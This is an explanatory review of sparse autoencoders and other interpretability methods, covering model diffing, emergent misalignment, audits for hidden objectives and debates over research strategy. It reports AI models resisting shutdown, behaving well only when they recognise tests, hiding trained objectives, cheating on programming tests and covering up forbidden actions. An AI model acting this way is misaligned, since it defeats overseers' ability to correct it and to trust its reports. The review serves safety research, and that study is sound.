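1. Train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts.
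2. Use a statistical model to select the few latents that best predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model compare texts that activate each selected latent with texts that do not, and describe the difference as a hypothesis.

Movva and colleagues compared this method with selecting entries of the embeddings directly, prompting a language model for hypotheses, topic modelling and counting short phrases. The autoencoder produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Rajiv Movva is a lead author of both papers, so the proposal's strongest support does not come from an independent group, although the comparison did test several methods on the same task.

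A latent can predict an outcome without causing it. For example, headlines about films might attract more readers only because a site publishes them at weekends. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by adding background variables, such as the day of publication, to the statistical model in the second step. Social scientists have also adopted the method, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) justifies its use of autoencoders by the same distinction between discovering concepts and detecting them.

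### Differences between models

Developers need to know how a new version of a model differs from the last, but fixed tests detect only the changes that someone thought to test for. Jiang and colleagues gave several models the same prompts and looked for sparse autoencoder latents that were active more often on one model's responses than on the others'. For example, they found that Grok-4 points out ambiguities in a question more often than nine other leading models. On average, the autoencoder's hypotheses described larger differences than those from two methods that used only language models, and those methods cost two to eight times as much.

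The autoencoder lost its advantage in quality when it was compared with a better method. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model note the differences between each pair of responses, then grouped similar notes and summarised each group. The resulting hypotheses were about as accurate and as interesting as the autoencoder's, and usually more general. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model's hypothesis was that the preview version used more tables, while the autoencoder's was that it used more of the vertical bars and hyphens that make up a table. Both were right, since the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

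In a model finetuned on risky financial advice, the language model detected that responses had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68, but the autoencoder did not. Neither method detected that another model had learned to assume its user was female, because the assumption rarely appeared in its answers to ordinary prompts. Kempf and colleagues consider such comparisons useful before a release, but not well enough tested to serve as a safety audit on their own. Their experiments measured quality, not cost, so an autoencoder may still be cheaper for comparing many models.

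### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to investigate emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect when they finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code and it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The OpenAI researchers produced the same effect by finetuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One of their models, trained on bad advice about cars, suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

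To find out what had changed inside the model, they trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations. They ran the model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, both before and after finetuning, and kept the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most. Then they steered the model with each of these and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

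The strongest of the ten latents activates on toxic speech by morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. Several of the other nine latents related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned morally dubious characters from its original training text. On their account, finetuning on bad advice strengthened these characters because they make bad advice more likely, and the model also took on the rest of their behaviour.

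The latent was also more active in some models that the usual test did not flag as misaligned. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. Even mild misalignment appeared only at 25% bad examples in health advice and 75% in code, but the latent became clearly more active at 5%. They describe this as a possible early warning. Each mixture produced a separate model, so "early" here means at a lower proportion of bad data. The models with 5% bad data also showed no misalignment, so the latent might have been reacting to something harmless. A more convincing case is a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet the latent was more active, and further tests did find more deception.

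Controlling emergent misalignment does not require an autoencoder. Wang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues applied difference-in-means to a model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many misaligned models better. Testing whether this direction also responds to 5% bad data would be informative. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with the autoencoder than with simpler approaches, and it gave them ready-made ideas about what had changed, which difference-in-means does not provide.

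They also acknowledge that this was an easy case, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, a language model could recognise it, and the finetuning was brief. When they ignored the 44 prompts and compared activations only on the finetuning data, the toxic latent and three of the sarcastic ones were still among the 100 that had increased most. Someone who did not know what to look for would have had to recognise them in that list. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeats the analysis on other models and indicates that this would be hard. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation increased in every model, but most of the latents with the largest changes had no apparent connection with alignment.

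### Searching for hidden behaviour

Auditing models for unknown faults is the use that matters most for safety. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded it, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who had not been told the objective then investigated the model, and three identified it. According to Wang and colleagues, some of the teams used autoencoders to identify the problem and trace it to the training data.

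The contest showed that autoencoders can contribute to a successful audit. But it involved four teams, one model and several tools, so it could not show whether a team would have failed without autoencoders. The same people also could not repeat the search once they knew the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which can repeat the search as often as necessary without remembering the answer.

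Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, which tests tools for uncovering hidden behaviours. They trained the models to show 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's interests, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They also used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses about its behaviour per attempt.

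With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second language model write many varied openings for a text and let the model under investigation continue them, which requires no access to activations. The autoencoder brought little benefit on any type of model. It did help in one group of attempts, with a model that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation:

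| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful attempts out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle (a language model that describes activations in words) | 14 |
| Varied openings for the model's answers | 15 |
| Varied openings for a text | 15 |

The autoencoder revealed latents for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. So the autoencoder worked as intended, but three other tools worked better.

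This comparison also has limits. The agent received only the latents that were active on 50 general prompts, which might not touch on the hidden behaviour. The autoencoder came from Goodfire. Jiang and colleagues used Goodfire's autoencoder for the same model and layer, and found no descriptions for about 4,000 of its 65,536 latents. They suggest the descriptions are missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features. A stronger agent might also make better use of the same information.

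Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found a similar ranking with models trained to hide a fact. Autoencoders consistently helped an auditing model guess the secret, but writing the first words of the audited model's answer worked better.

### Does the distinction fit the cases?

Sparse autoencoders have done better at discovery than at most tests with known concepts, as Peng and colleagues propose, but they don't always beat other methods at discovery. In the audits, nobody told the agent what to look for, and methods without access to activations still did better. In the comparisons between models, a better rival method matched the autoencoders. Autoencoders had their clearest wins on large collections of text, where the goal was to find which of thousands of properties go together or predict an outcome. A language model has trouble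 keeping count of so many properties, while an autoencoder labels every text in the same way.

Autoencoders can also do well with a known concept. Jiang and colleagues searched six collections for texts with a given property, and the autoencoder's latents matched or beat most other search methods. When they searched for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, an ordinary embedding returned a text about loops, while the autoencoder returned one that repeated itself. Peng and colleagues say they don't mean to rule out uses with known concepts.

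### Why discovery is harder to score

A discovery task, unlike a classification test, usually has no list of correct answers. Checking a hypothesis afterwards, as Peng and colleagues recommend, exposes false discoveries but not missed ones. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation has this gap.

Even true discoveries are difficult to rank. Kempf and colleagues separate how often a hypothesis applies (its frequency, *f*) from how often it then points to the right model (its accuracy, *a*). Earlier work had combined the two in one number, the difference in how often the models show the behaviour:

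difference = *f* × *a* − *f* × (1 − *a*) = *f*(2*a* − 1)

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right gets the same score, 0.10, as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, which is barely better than chance. Jiang and colleagues had used a difference score of this kind to show that their autoencoder beat language models. The rare hypothesis may matter more for safety. In the model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts. Neither a hypothesis's accuracy nor how often it applies shows whether it is worth knowing, so Kempf and colleagues asked three language models to rate how interesting each hypothesis was.

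Planting a behaviour in a model gives the audits a known correct answer, but the result depends on the investigator as well as the tool. One of the AuditBench models cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder showed latents for competitive programming problems, but the investigating agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not find the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that brief, narrow finetuning may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops over a whole training run, and that an agent may report a genuine problem nobody planted, which the scoring counts as a wrong guess.

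## Was it a mistake to optimize these scores, and what should replace them?

Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as a way to justify their decisions. An attribution map measures something else, such as how much a model's output would change if one pixel changed slightly. Critics of attribution scores, like critics of autoencoder scores, say researchers replaced the question people had asked with one a computer could answer, then spent years improving the answer.

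### An easier problem

By 2023, Chaszczewicz had found the same sequence in three areas of research. Developers present a method in a simple setting, with no guarantee that it will help with a real task. Other researchers test it more thoroughly and begin to doubt it. Then the tests give conflicting results, and nobody can say which version of the method suits which task. Attribution maps for images went through this whole sequence in about ten years.

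Attention weights determine how strongly a language model draws on each word of its input. Many researchers highlighted the words with the largest weights and treated them as the reasons for the model's answer. In 2019, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights or moved them to other words, and the answers often stayed almost the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that altering the weights separately for each text does not show that any single model would produce them. They successfully trained a whole model to use different weights, but these differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's did. In 2023, researchers were still arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's answers.

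The third area was explanations for networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Developers tested these methods numerically from the start, by planting patterns in artificial graphs and checking whether the method found them. Chaszczewicz still reports the same obstacles, so a lack of numerical tests can't be the whole cause. On this account, the technical problem that a method solves isn't connected to the task that a practitioner wants help with.

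Google DeepMind's interpretability team later criticised its own work on autoencoders in similar terms. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that the team made much slower progress in 2024 than it could have, because it measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. The team had hoped that autoencoders would make any activation readable, but six months after Bricken and colleagues' 2023 work, it had learned little about whether this was possible. A perfect reconstruction would have been informative, but nobody knew what it meant to reduce the error without eliminating it, or how small the error had to be before the latents became useful.

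Even a perfect set of features would leave much of a network unexplained. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies the connections between features. All features share a limited number of dimensions, so two features can appear strongly connected even if they never occur together. In the pentagon of five features, for example, a unit that reads one feature's direction also picks up 31% of each neighbour. Someone who read the connections literally would attribute to the network a rule it doesn't use.

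### A reasonable bet, checked late

The people who built autoencoders had to measure something, and they had no list of true features. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), who led the work on GPT-4's autoencoders, regards flawed metrics as normal in a healthy field. Gao expects researchers to find each metric's faults as they improve their scores on it, and then design a stronger one. Research on AI capabilities advanced very quickly this way, although nobody has a precise definition of general intelligence.

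The negative results fit this description fairly well. Several came from people who had wanted autoencoders to succeed. Rajamanoharan, who led the design of Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, was also a lead author of DeepMind's study of harmful requests, which was unfavourable to autoencoders. The correction also came faster this time. Five years passed between the first gradient maps and the tests with random weights, but less than two between the 2023 autoencoders and the broad comparisons with linear probes.

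Those comparisons needed no new methods, however, since linear probes were already familiar in 2023 and took little compute. Starting with reconstruction made sense while nobody knew whether the method would work on a large model. It is harder to defend spending another year on the curve without finding out whether a better position on it helped with anything.

Dan Hendrycks, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, commented under DeepMind's post that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". But he had doubted the whole approach for years, so his comment is weak evidence about the choice of scores in particular.

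### Blaming the tests

Korznikov and colleagues criticized how autoencoders are evaluated, not autoencoders themselves, and Chanin's audit also found fault with the benchmarks. Poor tests can explain why nobody is sure which autoencoder design is best. They explain less well why autoencoders lost to linear probes, because those experiments had labelled answers.

A test with correct labels can still be the wrong test. If a model has no single concept of harmful intent, a probe could detect harmful intent better than even a perfect autoencoder, yet the autoencoder could still be exactly what someone needed to trace the model's calculations. Smith and colleagues considered this possibility but still counted the result as evidence that autoencoders were the wrong tool for their purposes.

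### DeepMind's change of course

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give autoencoder research a lower priority. They assumed that if autoencoders were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a model that fakes good behaviour, they should already make something new possible. They said their own experiment was not enough to justify the change. They also relied on other groups' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, and on the shortage of successes against good baselines. Most of the successes they knew of came from narrow or artificial settings, with concepts so simple that an autoencoder would easily capture them.

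In the announcement, Smith and colleagues kept autoencoders as a tool, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour, and said that they might return to the research. They speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They admitted that it was extremely hard to tell a fixable flaw from a fundamental one, but they took Matryoshka autoencoders as an encouraging sign. They advised others to stop pursuing small gains in reconstruction and sparsity. A better project would take a known flaw, work out why it occurs, try a remedy and check that the flaw has shrunk.

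By December 2025 the team had a broader programme, which it called pragmatic interpretability. A project starts from a "North Star", a goal that matters for making advanced AI safe, and a task on today's models that tracks progress towards it. Nanda and colleagues call these downstream tasks "proxy tasks", as a reminder that success on them is not the goal itself. They advise researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and to invent something new only if these fail. Researchers may follow their curiosity at the start of a project, but the team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising.

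Their main example comes from Anthropic. On its existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction for the model's awareness of being tested. Subtracting this direction from the activations raised the rate to about 8%. Autoencoders did not beat this simple method, although the DeepMind researchers say that in 2024 they would certainly have predicted that autoencoders would do better.

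In another case, the researchers needed no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was working through maths problems, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

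### Anthropic's change of course

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the aim of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December, reports a substantial shift away from that aim. Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

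The shift happened partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. But most of Lindsey's reasons concern what models now do. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable guide to this. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The shift is therefore only weak evidence about the old scores, because a team whose long-term research was going well might make the same choice if an urgent problem came up.

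One of Anthropic's newer tools still relies on reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in ordinary text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, not directly for descriptions that are true or easy to understand, so in principle the two copies could settle on a private code in which, for example, "cake" meant suspicion.

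Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore judged the tool in other ways. Its descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers used the descriptions to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they checked these findings with independent methods. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than agents with the baselines. Reconstruction error can evidently be a good training objective, but DeepMind's team was wrong to also use it to judge whether the research was succeeding.

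Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that turn activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao published a defence of the older ambition four days after DeepMind's post, as a personal view rather than OpenAI's. Gao compares two ways of fixing a program. A programmer can add lines that print a few values, rerun the program and guess at the cause of the bug, or use a debugger to see everything the program is doing. The debugger often exposes several false assumptions at once. Partial methods are like the printed values, and may be too weak to distinguish a scheming model from an honest one that behaves the same way.

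Gao also argues that future systems may differ greatly from current ones, and that developers who don't know why a safety technique works can't tell when it will stop working. If they understand the mechanism, they have a better chance of seeing which changes would break the technique.

Gao wants to keep scores but make them much stricter. In one proposed test, a researcher describes when each feature is active, predicts its activations from the description alone, and puts the predictions into the model in place of the real values. If the model performs as well as before, the descriptions have captured what matters for its performance. The test combines two scores that researchers usually report separately, loss recovered and autointerpretability. An autoencoder could do well on loss recovered with a few dense, uninterpretable latents, or on autointerpretability with thousands of latents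 that are easy to describe but unimportant, but it would fail Gao's test in either case.

Gao says every current technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. This weakens the incentive to adopt a stricter test, because the results may look no more impressive than older ones.

Gao cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. A circuit is the group of parts in a network that together produce a particular behaviour. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than 1,500 attention channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new models designed to have few connections, whereas the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. Having easier models to study may explain the smaller circuits as much as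 better understanding does. Gao thinks the technique could be extended to existing models, and hopes to produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

A reply to Gao's post argues that no person can fully understand a model, because models absorb so much detail about the world. Even answering one question completely would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible but thinks it is worth attempting because success would be so valuable.

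Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) is far more optimistic. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped discover one of the standard examples of superposition, the hypothesis that led researchers to autoencoders. The essay says researchers misread the evidence. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, apparently at random. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape found on both.

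If this is right, researchers often didn't need to train a second network to untangle the first and could have studied the neurons directly. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI put the share of interpretable neurons in an older model at about 1.7%. Cammarata acknowledges that the new figure depends on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job, and warns against optimizing the number.

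Other researchers were unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Potts does not dismiss the field in general, and in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) he had described its success stories as multiplying fast.

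### Practical tasks are proxies too

Unlike a lower reconstruction error, a detector that catches more harmful requests is useful in itself. But safety researchers still use the task as a proxy, usually for the behaviour of models that don't exist yet. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lied strategically. They advise researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at a task without achieving the goal behind it. This is good advice, but it relies on researchers to find fault with a test on which their own method is doing well. Tests that outsiders design and keep secret from the method's developers would offer more protection.

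Even the Sonnet 4.5 result has two readings. Subtracting the direction may have revealed how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. Or the direction may have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the misbehaviour directly. Nanda and colleagues think the second reading is wrong but say researchers have to check for it.

Results on today's models may also fail to carry over to more capable ones. Forcing a model to begin its answer with chosen words is currently one of the best ways to extract a secret from it, but in another comment on DeepMind's post, a reader predicts that more capable models will recognise the trick. If so, a contest held now would favour a method that will soon stop working.

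Practical tasks can also favour methods that learn from labelled examples. To count a detector's errors, a tester needs requests that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, and anyone who has those requests can train a probe on some of them. A detection test doesn't measure whether an autoencoder can find concepts that nobody has thought to label. Nanda and colleagues value autoencoders for such discoveries, but recommend building a dataset once researchers know what they want to study.

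Testers can score discovery by hiding a fault in a model, as Marks and colleagues did in the audit that three of four teams solved. This is fairer to autoencoders, but DeepMind's researchers point out that the teams had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious. Some of the solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate text search, and it is unclear whether they would expose a goal that a model had developed by itself.

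A list of tasks can't include a danger that nobody has imagined. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey's team prefers to explore freely and uses objective tasks mainly to confirm what it finds. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if the model believed it was in real use. A numerical target could have spoiled the experiment. Researchers who searched for the direction that produced the most blackmail might have found only a direction for blackmail. Searching for directions that reduced the model's remarks about being tested would not have been enough either, because several directions stopped the remarks without producing any blackmail. DeepMind's researchers think this freedom suits a team with excellent judgement and early access to new models, and that most others need firmer limits.

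### What the two camps disagree about

Neither camp wants the other to stop. Nanda and colleagues call full reverse engineering one bet among several, and Gao agrees that a field needs good feedback from experiments. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a response to both posts, argues that each side is right about something important but is also missing something. The camps disagree about how many researchers should work on each approach, which depends on several questions that existing experiments do not answer.

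Researchers disagree about how much understanding safety requires. Nanda and colleagues think that a network's behaviour has a few prominent causes that people can follow, plus a long tail of messy rules that people may never explain. They are willing to leave the tail unexplained. That will be enough if dangerous behaviour has prominent causes, but not if a capable model's plans can be part of the tail. A supporter of Gao's position adds that a model trained to satisfy a detector may learn to evade it, and thinks that deeper understanding would be harder to evade.

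They also disagree about whether the value of research can be seen early. DeepMind's team wants results within about ten years, and particularly values work that would be useful if very powerful AI arrives in two to five. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that demanding early results drives people away from fundamental discoveries. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental steps. Nanda and colleagues grant that objections like Ngo's might be right, and say their team is divided. They still expect open-ended research to attract more people than it should, because researchers enjoy it.

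Gao's strict test could help answer whether full understanding is possible, which is partly a question of fact. If most neurons are as clear as Cammarata believes, researchers should be able to replace those neurons' activity with predictions from written descriptions and still have a working model. A failure would be harder to interpret, because small errors in thousands of individually good descriptions could add up to a broken model.
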